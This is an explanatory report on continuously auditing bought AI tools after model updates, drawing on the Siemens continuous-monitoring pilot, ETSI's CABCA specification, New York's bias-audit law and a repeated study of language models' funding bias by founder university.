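# Continuous assurance for purchased AI systems after each model update

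## How a purchased AI system changes, and what it means to audit it continuously

Companies that buy AI systems seldom own the model inside them. For example, a manufacturer buys software that reads supplier invoices, extracts the supplier, date and amounts, and proposes a ledger account for each cost. The software vendor has not trained its own model, so the software sends each invoice to an endpoint, the network address where a model provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google answers requests, and passes the reply back to the accounts department. In spring, the manufacturer tests the software on several hundred old invoices, likes the results and starts using it. Continuous auditing is a way to keep such a test up to date. Auditors developed it for billing and accounting systems. They test controls and data automatically, at short intervals or after set events, instead of once a year.

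This case is ordinary. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) is a guide from the American accounting bodies whose internal-control framework many companies follow. It includes almost the same tool as a sample entry in a company's register of AI uses: invoice extraction, owned by accounts payable, running on a third party's GPT-4o, and of moderate importance. For this entry, COSO suggests examining how often the vendor updates the model, among other risks.

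### What can change under the tool

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) sorts such changes by whether the name in the request still refers to the same model. Product drift means the provider has replaced, redirected or withdrawn the model behind the name. Version drift means the model is the same but the provider serves it differently, with new infrastructure, safety filters or default settings.

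New weights, the learned numbers that determine what a model returns, normally arrive under a new name. Whether the invoice tool starts using them depends on the kind of name the vendor wrote into its software. An alias is a general name that the provider may point at newer models. Google Cloud moves its auto-updated aliases to each new stable release, and OpenAI's *Changelog* lists four new snapshots behind the alias chat-latest between 5 May and 6 August 2026, each time with advice to use a different model for production work. A pinned version is a name meant to keep returning one fixed model. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of bad habits in software built on language models, counts reliance on an alias as a defect because weights, prompts and filters can then change without any change to the vendor's own code. It proposes calling the dated version (gpt-4o-2024-11-20 instead of gpt-4o),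 logging that name with every run, and switching versions only through the company's usual change approval.

A model's name does not reliably show whether it is an alias or a pinned version. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that model, whereas claude-sonnet-4-6, which has the same format, is pinned. Nor does a version number guarantee that the model will stay the same. Facchini found that on 8 October 2026 Google announced that requests for gemini-3.7-flash now went to gemini-3.8-flash. Providers also retire pinned versions. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gives 11 December 2026 as the shutdown date for gpt-5-2025-08-07 and recommends gpt-5.6-sol as the replacement. A vendor that pinned the older model can delay changing models only until that date.

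Version drift is harder to date. Anthropic keeps the weights fixed for each model ID, but the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around them can change. Anthropic says such an update is the most likely cause when a stable model starts to behave differently. OpenAI may alter the numerical configuration of its servers "a few times a year". Some of these changes are dated. On 3 February 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster by reworking the software that runs it, with the weights unchanged. On 1 July, Anthropic redeployed its model Fable 5 with a new safety filter, also with unchanged weights. On 13 March, OpenAI fixed a small bug in GPT-5.4's image encoder, the component that turns a picture into input for the model, and told customers that some image tasks might improve and that they didn't need to do anything. For a tool that reads scanned invoices, that fix could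 matter more than many new releases. It is also hard to place in Facchini's division, because an outsider can hardly tell whether a model with a repaired encoder is still the same model.

The vendor can itself change the system by rewriting the system prompt, the standing instructions that its software sends with each invoice. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that every organisation in the chain can add such a prompt, often without knowing what the others have added. A company that finds a bias in the output then cannot tell whose instructions caused it. The vendor can also switch to another provider, or just to another host. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the alias opus stands for Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's own service and for Opus 4.6 on Microsoft Foundry, according to Anthropic's *Model configuration*. Software that relied on the alias would get a different model after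 a move between the two, even though the alias stayed the same.

The manufacturer can see very little of this because it reaches the endpoint only through the vendor's software. It sees the coded invoices, and it learns of a retirement or a new provider if the vendor announces one. The vendor can also see its own prompt, the provider's emails and changelogs, and the model name returned with each response. OpenAI is a partial exception to Facchini's account, in which the response does not show that anything has changed under either kind of drift. It can return a "system fingerprint", an identifier for the combination of weights, infrastructure and configuration behind a reply. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* guide describes the fingerprint as a way for callers to track changes. But it also changes when the caller alters its own request settings, it does not identify which component changed, and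 it goes to the vendor's servers. Unless the vendor reports a new filter, new hardware or a rewritten prompt, the accounts department can detect the change only if someone notices that the tool is coding invoices differently.

### Who controls the system, and who answers for it

| Party | What it controls | What it can test | What it answers for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Weights, model names, safety filters, servers | The model in general use | Its contract with the vendor, and legal duties on model makers |
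| Vendor | System prompt, choice of provider and model name | The whole product, on its own sample documents | Its contract with the buyer |
| Buyer | Whether and how to use the tool, and the human checks around it | Results on its own invoices | Its accounts and decisions |
| Auditor | Nothing in the system | The buyer's controls, and evidence from buyer and vendor | Its own opinion |
| Regulator | The rules | Mostly evidence that others supply | Enforcing the rules |

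The EU's AI Act similarly divides the upper part of this chain into model providers, system providers and the deployers who use the system. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) observes that model providers generally have more technical expertise and money, while system providers and deployers are better placed to understand the setting. The same split appears after an update, when the provider knows what it changed but nothing about the manufacturer's chart of accounts, and the manufacturer doesn't know what changed.

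*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes the "accountability horizon" as the limited view that companies have of the supply chain beyond their contractual partners. Contracts alone do not close this gap. The manufacturer has a contract with the vendor but usually none with the provider. Even the vendor cannot examine a bought model the way it could examine one built in-house. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) attributes this limit to the division of control among several companies.

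*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a user may be unaware of a risk it is supposed to manage: a supplier keeps it confidential, the supplier has not noticed it, or it arises only when two suppliers' technologies interact. No disclosure clause covers the last case. A provider's new filter and a vendor's old prompt might each pass their owner's tests but fail together on the manufacturer's invoices, even though nobody withheld anything.

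The manufacturer is still responsible for its accounts, and Facchini thinks this exposes a weakness in existing proposals for continuous auditing of AI. Minkkinen and colleagues argued in 2022 that periodic audits are poorly suited to changing systems, and recommended near-real-time checks inside the organisation that operates the system. Facchini objects that this assumes the organisation can change what it monitors, whereas the buyer of a hosted model neither makes the changes nor sees when they happen. The objection applies more to repairing the system than to detecting changes. The manufacturer cannot restore the old weights, but it can retest the tool, send more invoices to a clerk, or stop using it.

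### Controls, tests and independent opinions

A control is a procedure, human or automated, that prevents or detects a specified error. In the accounts department, one control might send every invoice above €10,000 to a clerk, who checks the account the tool proposes before the company pays. To test that control, an auditor picks a sample of large invoices and looks for evidence that the clerk checked each one. To test the model, someone runs invoices whose correct accounts are known through the tool and counts the errors. The company needs both tests, because the clerk cannot catch mistakes on invoices that never reach her, and an accurate model doesn't show that she did her checks.

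Suppose the spring test covered 500 invoices, the tool coded 480 of them correctly, and the company set a minimum of 470. The spring result is the baseline, the figure against which the company compares later behaviour. If a rerun in October gives 455, the result is an exception, meaning that it falls outside the preset limit and raises an alert that someone must resolve. A regression is a case or measure on which the new version does worse than the old one. Regressions can occur even when the total stays the same, since a rerun that again gives 480 might contain fifteen new errors and fifteen corrected ones. Partly for this sort of reason, COSO expects companies to rely increasingly on several tolerances at once, for matters such as accuracy, bias and data leakage, instead of a single pass mark.

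Monitoring and auditing can use the same software. In monitoring, management checks its own work, as when the accounts department watches the tool it uses. An audit requires someone independent of that department, such as an internal auditor or an outside firm, who chooses the tests and reports to somebody else, such as the board. If the accounts manager can lower the limit from 470 to 450 on a bad day, the company is monitoring the tool, not auditing it, however often the tests run. COSO makes a related distinction between ongoing evaluations, which are part of daily work, and separate evaluations, which are periodic and go deeper. It sees a use for both because the daily figures may not reveal a gradual loss of accuracy.

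Continuous auditing can take place at intervals, whose length depends on how fast errors can build up. In one of COSO's illustrative cases, a legal team uses a tool to find termination clauses in supplier contracts. Quarterly monitoring reveals that a vendor's update to the text-recognition software has made the results worse, and the team goes back to the old version within 24 hours. However, the fault could have been in place for nearly three months before the quarterly check. Testing each new version when it arrives would shorten the delay, provided that someone announces or detects it. The team can go back to the old version only while it still exists.

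An independent professional provides assurance by gathering sufficient evidence about something, comparing it with agreed criteria and reporting a conclusion in writing for others to use. An attestation, in the plain sense, is a signed statement that something is true or that someone did something. A vendor could sign a regression attestation, a dated statement that it reran specified tests on a named new version, with the results. The buyer can then hold the signer to the statement, but the signature does not make the vendor independent. A service auditor's report comes from an independent auditor, who examines a supplier's controls and writes for the supplier's customers and their auditors.

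### Three separate questions

Auditing a purchased AI system after an update involves three questions: has the system changed, does the change matter for this use, and who may rely on the answer? Each question requires different evidence, and a good answer to one can leave the others unanswered.

To find out whether the system has changed, a buyer or vendor can check model names, fingerprints and providers' notices, or send the same inputs again and compare the replies. One pair of differing replies is weak evidence of a change, because language models vary from one call to the next. OpenAI warns of a small chance of different output even when the request and the fingerprint match. Detecting a change from replies therefore takes repeated calls and a statistical comparison. This test is cheap to run because it doesn't require knowing the right account for an invoice, but for the same reason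 it can't show whether the system chose the right one.

Only a comparison with correct answers can show whether a change matters for coding invoices. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) discuss users who cannot tell why the same input now gives a different output. They argue that disclosing every update would overload these users, disclosing none would undermine their grounds for relying on the system, and halting updates would let the system become outdated. They propose thresholds to identify changes large enough to affect how a particular person works with the system. How large that is depends on the person's job. For example, on 29 May 2026 OpenAI extended the default retention of cached prompts to 24 hours for customers without a zero-retention arrangement. No accuracy test would detect this change, but it might matter a good deal to a privacy officer.

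An update that improves a model can also lead users to miss errors. Ferrario and Hatherley stress that users learn over time where a system is weak. That knowledge becomes outdated when the system changes, so a clerk who checks the places where the old model went wrong may miss errors that a better model makes elsewhere, even if there are fewer of them. Results can also change without a model update if the inputs change. In an example from COSO, a procurement tool misread the discount terms in a supplier's new contract template as "no discount".

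Who can rely on a test result depends on who ran the test and what it covers. The manufacturer's own test can justify its decision to keep using the tool. Its outside auditor will want to know who chose the invoices, which version of the model was tested, and whether staff could repeat the test until it came out well. Another customer of the same vendor can learn little from the result because its suppliers and accounts are different. The vendor could run one test for all its customers, but it has the most to lose from a bad result, and its test covers its own sample documents. Regulators write rules for a class of systems, but a test, as Facchini notes, can measure only the model served under a given name on a given date.

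## Siemens, 2006: testing controls continuously and handling the alerts

Between 1986 and 1991, researchers at AT&T Bell Laboratories built a system for the company's internal auditors, who had to check large billing systems that no longer produced paper. *The Continuous Audit of Online Systems* (Vasarhelyi and Halper, 1991) described how the system drew key figures from the billing systems and displayed them on an auditor's workstation. It compared the figures with preset standards and raised an alarm when one was too far from its standard. The auditors could then concentrate on the exceptions, which *The coming age of continuous monitoring and auditing* (Vasarhelyi, 2011) called "audit by exception". At first the system used only the billing software's existing files and reports. A later phase was to put monitoring inside the billing software, which would let the auditors check far more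 but would also interfere with that software.

### Turning an audit programme into rules

Siemens adopted the method because its audits were too slow. The company ran its business on SAP, a suite of software for purchasing, payments and accounts, and the auditors had to cover every SAP module at every site. *Continuous IT System Auditing*, a master's thesis by Walker (2015), gives the figures, most of them from a 2012 paper by Vasarhelyi and colleagues. One audit took almost 70 person-days, plus flights, and the auditors could reach each site only once every two years. That was not often enough for the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 US law that requires listed companies to vouch for their financial controls. Siemens wanted to comply without hiring more auditors.

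*Continuous Monitoring of Business Process Controls* (2006), by Alles, Brennan, Kogan and Vasarhelyi, reports on the resulting pilot in the company's US internal IT audit department. They built a separate system on top of SAP and gave it read-only access. This kept the auditors independent of the staff who ran SAP and prevented a fault in the audit software from altering the company's records.

An audit programme is a list of instructions for people, and a single instruction can combine a fact that software can look up with a question that an auditor has to judge. For example, an auditor might have to check that a site's password rules are adequate. Software can check every night that the minimum password length is at least eight characters, but it can't decide whether eight is enough for a site where contractors share terminals. The Siemens team had to redesign parts of the programme to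 separate these two kinds of work before it could automate it.

The department first thought it could automate 25% of its audit steps. After it reworked them, the figure was 68%, and many checks moved from a two-year cycle to a daily one. Walker also cites another count from the 2006 paper, in which half of the controls needed little or no change and the team could re-engineer another quarter. The two counts don't match exactly, perhaps because one covers audit steps and the other controls, but both are far above the first estimate.

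People still performed the other 32% of the steps. Siemens expected some of these steps to become unnecessary because daily automated checks would supply more consistent evidence than occasional manual ones. But Walker quotes a warning from the American standards agency NIST that constant monitoring of weak controls can create "a false sense of security".

His savings estimate needs similar caution. He calculates savings of $53.4 million in the first year and $271 million over five years, using a system cost of $1 million and a labour saving of 68%. These figures are consistent with cutting a compliance bill of $80 million a year by 68% and subtracting the $1 million once. He assumes that 68% of the steps make up 68% of the work, but the steps that are easiest to automate may also be the quickest to do by hand. He also leaves out the cost of investigating whatever the software flags.

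### One exception, from rule to record

Suppose the manufacturer with the invoice tool sets up monitoring like Siemens's. Its accounting software sends every invoice above €10,000 to a clerk, and the limit is a setting that other software can read.

The rule requires the limit to match the approved figure of €10,000. The threshold is zero, so any higher value is an exception. On Wednesday night the monitoring software reads €50,000 and raises an alert with the setting, the value and the time. The alert goes to the head of accounts payable, who is responsible for it, with a copy to internal audit. It does not go only to the administrator who maintains the setting, because he may have caused the problem.

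The head of accounts payable opens the change log and sees that the administrator raised the limit that morning. The administrator explains that he wanted to clear a backlog. In the meantime, 37 invoices between €10,000 and €50,000 have gone through without a check. The administrator restores the limit, and the clerk reviews the 37 invoices. On Thursday night the software finds the limit back at €10,000, and internal audit closes the exception once the clerk has finished. The record contains the rule as it stood on Wednesday, the value found, the owner, the cause, the invoices affected, the fix and the closing date.

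If management had approved the higher limit, the setting would have been right and the rule out of date. Someone would then have to change the rule, and that change would need its own approval and entry in the record. Otherwise the easiest way to clear an alert would be to loosen the rule behind it.

### When there are too many alerts

Alles and colleagues considered preventing "alarm floods" critical to the whole project. They arranged the alerts in a hierarchy and routed them by role. With a hierarchy, a faulty template that changes the same setting at 50 sites can produce one main alert with 50 entries under it, instead of prompting 50 separate investigations.

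Even a small error rate can flood auditors with false alerts. Suppose a company runs 200 rules every day at 50 sites, and 0.5% of these 10,000 checks flag something harmless. At 20 minutes each, the resulting 50 false alerts take nearly 17 hours to review, a full day's work for two auditors. Under the old two-year cycle, the same rules with the same error rate would have produced 50 false alerts in two years. *How active learning and process mining can act as Continuous Auditing catalyst* describes such floods as a critical obstacle to adopting the method, because they can incapacitate an internal audit department.

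The same paper names two remedies from later research. In 2012, Perols and Murthy proposed information fusion, which combines several signals about a case before anyone looks at it. In 2016, Li and colleagues proposed belief functions, a way of calculating with incomplete evidence. For each rule an invoice triggers, a belief function puts some weight on "this is an error" and leaves the rest undecided. For example, a supplier's new bank account might put a weight of 0.6 on error, and an amount just below the approval limit a weight of 0.5. An invoice that triggers both rules then scores 1 − (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.8, so the auditor looks at it before an invoice that triggers only one.

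The formula works only if the two rules provide independent evidence. If the same fact triggers both, the score counts it twice. Ranking also doesn't reduce the number of alerts, so an auditor who only has time for the top 20 will miss a real error at number 45 unless she also checks a few alerts from further down the list.

Companies adopted the method anyway. *Putting Continuous Auditing Theory into Practice*, a 2008 follow-up to the Siemens paper, cites a PricewaterhouseCoopers survey in which half of the responding firms already used some kind of continuous auditing in 2006, though that could cover a wide range of practices. Siemens itself went further in a separate project, using software from the company ACL to flag exceptions between purchase and payment in more than 250 units, according to Treasury & Risk's *Raising Red Flags* (2008).

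### What changes when the model belongs to someone else

Siemens could read its own settings. If the limit was €10,000 on Monday and €50,000 on Wednesday, somebody had changed it. The manufacturer, however, sees only the accounts that its tool proposes, and more than one proposal can be right. A bill for mending a warehouse door might reasonably go to "repairs" or "building costs", and the model might propose different accounts on different days even though nobody has changed anything.

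The company therefore has to replace the comparison of two values with a minimum score, such as 470 correct accounts on 500 test invoices. One wrong invoice no longer counts as an exception, and if the company tests often, a score that varies will sometimes fall below the minimum by chance. Someone also has to decide in advance which accounts count as correct for each invoice. A large part of the judgment here goes into preparing the test, whereas at Siemens much of it came after the alert.

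Known false alerts are also harder to handle with a language model. A harmless deviation in an SAP setting triggers the same alert every night, so the auditors can investigate it once and suppress it. A language model may get different invoices wrong on each run, which would make last month's list of harmless exceptions of little use.

| Step | SAP settings | A purchased model |
|---|---|---|
| When to test | Every day | At fixed intervals, and after any update the buyer hears of |
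| Rule | The setting matches the approved value | The tool codes enough test invoices correctly |
| Threshold | Often no deviation at all | A minimum score, overall and for the riskiest kinds of invoice |
| Alert and owner | Sent according to role | The same, but the owner must be able to restrict the tool |
| Investigation | Read the change log | Rerun the failed invoices and question the vendor |
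| Fix | Restore the setting | Add human checks, return to an older version if one is available, or stop using the tool |
| Record | Value, cause, fix and dates | The same, plus the model version if the vendor supplies it |

This change weakens the investigation most. The Siemens auditors could trace a deviation to a particular setting. The manufacturer can rerun the failed invoices to find out whether the errors persist and which suppliers they affect, but it can't tell from the rerun whether the provider changed the model or the vendor rewrote its prompt. If the vendor doesn't answer, the manufacturer may have to close the exception without knowing the cause. It can still do so responsibly if it has corrected the affected invoices and added enough checks for the next ones.

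The Siemens approach applies directly to the controls around the model, such as the €10,000 limit, because these are in the buyer's own software. Singh and Best (2019), in *Design and implementation of continuous monitoring and auditing in SAP*, turned business rules into adjustable controls and tested them in a simulation on a large sample of accounts payable transactions. The manufacturer could similarly flag every invoice that the tool assigns to an account it has never used for that supplier. This check covers live invoices and needs no access to the model, but it will flag some correct results and miss any error the tool has made from the start.

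### Proposals for continuous auditing of AI

AT&T and Siemens tried continuous auditing on working business systems, but the proposals for AI have so far come mostly from literature reviews and standards work. In *Continuous Auditing of Artificial Intelligence*, Minkkinen, Laine and Mäntymäki (2022) argued for near-real-time checks and scored existing AI auditing tools and frameworks on six criteria, with one point for each: real-time operation, regular repetition, data collection, automation, preset criteria and a legal requirement.

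In their text, seven of 35 tools and frameworks scored five or six points, ten scored three or four, and 18 scored two or fewer. Their table lists 38, with eight, eleven and 19 in those groups. Fewer met the criterion of regular repetition than any other, although it is the one criterion essential to continuous auditing.

Even a high score is weak evidence that a method works, because Minkkinen and colleagues assessed published descriptions and did not try the methods on a real system. Two of the three full scores went to guidance documents from the UK and Singapore data protection authorities. The six criteria also leave out the auditor's access to the system. The three researchers stress that continuous auditing requires continuous access and therefore consider it most suitable for internal auditors, but an internal auditor at a company that buys its model doesn't have that access.

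They also point out that automated auditing can become as opaque as the systems it checks, so the auditing software needs auditing too, and so on without end. They recommend keeping the auditing software simple and transparent. For the manufacturer, that favours counting the correct accounts on a fixed set of invoices over having a second language model grade the first.

ETSI, a European standards body, describes the procedure in much more detail in *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026). The method, known as CABCA, repeatedly checks whether an AI system still meets specified requirements. An organisation using it turns each requirement into a measure with a threshold and a testing frequency. Software collects the evidence, compares the results with the thresholds and updates the system's status. If a result fails, the organisation takes corrective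 action, and the next round of measurements shows whether it worked. A round can start after a planned event, such as a system update, or a sign of trouble, such as falling performance. The provider may assess itself or give an outside body access to the evidence. ETSI also envisages a "living certificate", which a certification body's software could renew or revoke as new data arrive. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to assess their conformity and to monitor them once they are on the market, but it does not explicitly mandate ETSI's continuous method.

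One of ETSI's two examples would suit a buyer quite well. A support assistant must not leak personal data, so software scans its outputs and logs every week and after every deployment. The assistant passes because the measured rate is 0.3% of entries, below the limit of 0.5%. A buyer that keeps the outputs can scan them this way every week, but it can scan after a deployment only if it learns that one has happened.

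In ETSI's other example, a model forecasts demand for a retailer, and software compares current data with the training data using the population stability index, which measures how much two distributions differ. The index reaches 0.27, above the limit of 0.20, so the forecasting system loses its conformant status, and the plan is to retrain the model by a set date. A buyer would depend on the provider for both the comparison and the retraining, because it has neither the training data nor the means to retrain.

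However, the manufacturer could calculate the same index from its own invoices. For each type of invoice, it would subtract the old share of the total from the new share, multiply the difference by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old, and then add up the results. If foreign invoices rose from 20% to 40% of the total between spring and autumn, and domestic ones fell from 80% to 60%, the index would be about 0.196, just below ETSI's limit. The manufacturer would learn that its spring test set no longer resembles its current invoices, but it would learn nothing about the model.

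ETSI assigns most of the work to the party under audit, typically the provider, and expects it to have in-depth knowledge of the algorithms and the training. The evidence can include model parameters. The provider has all the resulting documents, while the company operating the system gets "monitoring dashboards and alerts". A buyer using CABCA can therefore ask the provider for more than it can carry out itself. Both of ETSI's examples involve invented companies named ACME, so they illustrate the procedure without testing it. Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute that helped write the specification, calls it the first of its kind in an announcement titled *Continuous auditing of AI systems in accordance with the EU AI Act*.

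Other proposals are at a similar stage. Brackmann, in *Keeping AI in Check*, derives a process for continuous ethical auditing from a literature review. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating whole AI systems, separates calendar-based reviews, continuous monitoring, scheduled challenges to the controls, and reassessments after particular events. Its schedules and thresholds are illustrative defaults, and it presents the benefit of separating these activities as a hypothesis. Following this pattern, the manufacturer might check live invoices daily for unusual accounts and rerun its 500 test invoices every quarter and as soon as the vendor announces a new model.

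## A bias audit repeated after a year: what still held

The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 144 of 2021* bars employers from using software to screen candidates for jobs or promotions unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since July 2023. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an employer may rely on an audit for one year from its date.

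For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor calculates the share of each sex and ethnic group that gets through and divides it by the share for the most successful group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women get through, the impact ratio for women is 0.8. US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Local Law 144 sets no pass mark and requires no action after a bad result, although discrimination law still applies. The employer must make sure the audit happens, even if a vendor built the tool.

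The agency's guidance ties the deadline to the calendar and does not mention changes to the tool. An employer whose vendor switches to a new model two months after the audit can apparently rely on the old result for another ten months. Whether that is reasonable depends on how much a result changes in a year, which we can only find out by repeating the test.

### The ChatGPT comparison of 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, put the same questions to the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the first version of their paper, they asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and journalists asked whether ChatGPT was getting dumber, but GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 7.4% to 86.8%.

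Narayanan and Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". In most cases neither version had really checked for divisors. The critics distinguished a model's capability (what it can do) from its behaviour (what it does in response to a particular prompt). GPT-4's behaviour had changed, but they saw no evidence that it had lost a capability.

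Chen and colleagues later tested GPT-4 on a mix of primes and composites. Its accuracy still fell, from 84.0% in March to 51.1%, about the same as tossing a coin. The March score is higher than Narayanan and Kapoor's account would suggest, perhaps because their test left out composites with small factors, which are easier to recognise.

The programming test is a clearer example of the distinction. In March, 52% of GPT-4's answers ran unedited and passed the tests, but in June only 10% did. The June version had begun putting formatting marks around its code, although the prompt asked for code only. Once Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the pass rate rose from 52% in March to 70% in June. The update would therefore have broken a product that ran GPT-4's code directly, but improved one that removed the marks first. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted this point, writing that a change in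 behaviour can break software even if the capability remains.

A test in the buyer's own setup measures the model's behaviour, which is what the buyer needs to know, but it does not show that the model has become worse in general. Zou told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very difficult to say whether either model had done so.

Between its March and June versions, GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers to an opinion survey. Chen and colleagues also ran each version twice, and 2.8% of answers changed between the March runs and 7.0% between the June runs. Most of the 27% therefore came from the update, not from the model's ordinary variation.

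However, the March and June snapshots were different versions, so a customer who had pinned the March version should have seen none of these changes. Testing whether a pinned version stays the same requires calling it by the same version name on two dates and comparing the outputs.

### One test on three dates

Facchini did this with an invented venture fund. A language model reads a short startup pitch and decides whether to invest and, if so, how many euros. The pitch, for a language-learning app, stays the same while the founder's name and university vary. There are 36 names, three male and three female for each of six origins: White American, French, Han Chinese, Latinx, Kurdish and Roma. Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua are the elite universities, and Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology are the others. Facchini submitted each of the 216 resulting founders 25 times, so a single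 run of one model took 5,400 calls.

Facchini tested four models on 14 September 2025 and six on 14 September 2026. Six models ran again on 18 and 19 October 2026, with five additional pitches. The three rounds took 248,400 calls in total. The prompt files from the two September rounds are byte-for-byte identical, so the wording of the question cannot explain a difference between their results.

The main measure is the extra money that goes to founders from elite universities. In September 2025, OpenAI's gpt-4.1 gave them €16,950 more on average than other founders, and the average investment was about €121,000. Facchini divided this gap by the standard deviation of the amounts (a measure of their spread), about €36,000, to get an effect size, known as Cohen's d, of 0.47. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect. If the amounts follow a bell curve, a d of 0.47 means that a randomly chosen founder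 from an elite university gets more than a randomly chosen other founder about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no premium.

Facchini does not claim that this premium is unfair. Education is not a protected attribute, and an investor might have economic reasons to value an elite degree. Facchini uses the premium because it is large and common enough to track from year to year.

### The model that kept its name

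After a year, only gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, a pinned version, was still available under its old name and through the same access path. Its premium for elite universities had fallen from d = 0.47 (€16,950) to d = 0.37 (€12,966). In 2025, French names had received more than White American ones (d = 0.30), but this advantage had disappeared. The penalty for having studied in Britain instead of the United States had shrunk by 79%, and the penalty for having studied in China by 60%.

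Facchini tracked nine such effects and first tested them together. The pattern as a whole had probably changed, since the joint test gave p = 0.005. If nothing had changed, differences this large would turn up by chance about once in 200 attempts.

It is much harder to say which of the nine effects changed. Each name accounts for 150 of the 5,400 calls, so if the model happens to favour "Jake Williams", that quirk is repeated 150 times. A test that treats every call as separate evidence will overstate how much the auditor knows about men, or about White Americans. The stricter method therefore treats the 36 names as the units. Running nine tests also increases the chance of a false alarm, so a standard correction makes each one harder to pass. The fall in the elite premium passes the corrected test when calls are the units (p = 0.029), but when names are the units its p-value is 0.585 and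 none of the nine effects passes.

The elite premium may still have changed. With 36 names, the study could reliably detect only a change of about 0.18 or more, before any correction, and the measured change was 0.10. A further test did rule out a change as large as 0.20. An auditor could therefore report that the results had shifted and that the elite premium had not shifted very far, but could not say with confidence whether French names still had an advantage.

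In 2025, Facchini's software did not store the model name returned with each response. Billing records support the identity of the other three models from that year, but OpenAI's usage history no longer went back that far. The evidence that gpt-4.1 gave the 2025 answers is that the program requested it. Even if gpt-4.1 did give them, the answers are not enough to tell version drift from product drift. Facchini interprets the change as version drift, but claims only that requests for the same model name returned something different.

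The weakest point is that nobody knows how much gpt-4.1's results vary between runs. Facchini repeated the run after five weeks and got an elite premium of 0.38, close to September's 0.37. For the elite, French, Han Chinese and British-university effects, the change over the year was at least four times as large as the change over five weeks. For women, Latinx names and Kurdish names, the two changes were similar in size. But a single repeat can land close to the first result by luck, which would make almost any change over the year look large by comparison.

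Other models in the study were much less steady. Over the same five weeks, the premium of Anthropic's claude-fable-5-1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88, a change that passes the stricter test, although neither the settings nor the returned model name had changed. The share of its answers that were exactly €420,000 rose from 4.7% to 28.2%. The premium of OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol fell from 0.34 to 0.17, and within its September run it was 0.27 in the first half and 0.42 in the second. The stricter tests confirm neither of gpt-5.6-sol's swings, but swings of this size make it risky to read a fall of 0.10 over a year as a lasting change. Several runs in each month would have given better evidence than single large runs a year apart. The buyer of an invoice tool has the same problem on a smaller scale, and should run its test several times in the first week to learn how much the score varies when nothing has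 changed.

### What happened to the premium in the successors

For the other three models, Facchini could test only the providers' current replacements. OpenAI also had a successor to gpt-4.1, which makes four pairs of older and newer models. The figures for the OpenAI pair come from the same day, while those for the other pairs are a year apart, so their differences may partly reflect the passage of time.

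| Provider | Older model | Successor | Premium (d) | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | gpt-4.1 | gpt-5.6-sol | 0.37 → 0.34 | €12,966 → €24,987 |
| Google | gemini-2.0-flash | gemini-3.7-flash | 0.42 → 0.41 | €32,141 → €21,051 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.24 → 0.77 | €31,421 → €75,055 |
| Mistral | mistral-large-2411 | mistral-large-2512 | 0.23 → 0.51 | €24,084 → €19,691 |

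The overall pattern of nine effects differed in all four pairs. For the elite premium alone, only DeepSeek's change survives correction.

The table also shows that the effect size (d) and the gap in euros can change differently. Mistral's gap shrank slightly, but its d more than doubled because the new model's amounts are much less spread out, with a standard deviation of €39,000 instead of €106,000. OpenAI's d hardly changed, although its gap nearly doubled. Two auditors could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same responses about whether the premium had grown. To prevent this, a baseline should state its measure as well as its date, and preferably include the raw averages.

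In DeepSeek's successor, the premium for elite universities has also mostly shifted from the amount of funding to the decision to fund. The older model was only 7 percentage points more likely to fund founders from elite universities, but it gave those it funded €30,435 more than other funded founders. The new model is 33 points more likely to fund them and gives them only €9,403 more. An audit that looked only at the amounts given to funded founders would have found that the premium had shrunk by two thirds, and missed that founders from less famous universities were now much more likely to get nothing.

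New York's impact ratio would show the change. Half of the invented founders went to elite universities, so the published averages imply that the older model funded about 62% of elite founders and 56% of the rest, a ratio of 0.89. By the same calculation, the new model funded about 91% and 57%, a ratio of 0.63. Education is not a category in Local Law 144, but if a protected category had shifted this way, an employer that changed models shortly after its audit could have shown a result comfortably above the four-fifths line for most of a year while using a tool well below it.

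### What the models had in common

The direction of the premium hardly changed. Founders from elite universities received more in all 16 runs of the original pitch, across five providers and 13 months. The premium ranged from 0.17 to 0.88.

To check that the premium was not specific to language-learning apps, Facchini gave six models five more pitches: delivery routing, bookkeeping, energy monitoring, physiotherapy and second-hand children's clothes. With the original pitch, that made 36 combinations of model and pitch. The premium was positive in 35 and passed the stricter test in 33. The three that failed all came from gpt-5.6-sol. Facchini had planned to measure only the amounts given to funded founders but later switched to a measure that counts a refusal as zero. Under the planned measure, 33 combinations also pass, but DeepSeek's physiotherapy result is one of the three that fail.

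The premium varied by business. For each model except gpt-5.6-sol, the largest premium was between 1.6 and 2.7 times the smallest. The pitches always ran in the same order, so some of this variation could come from a change during the run.

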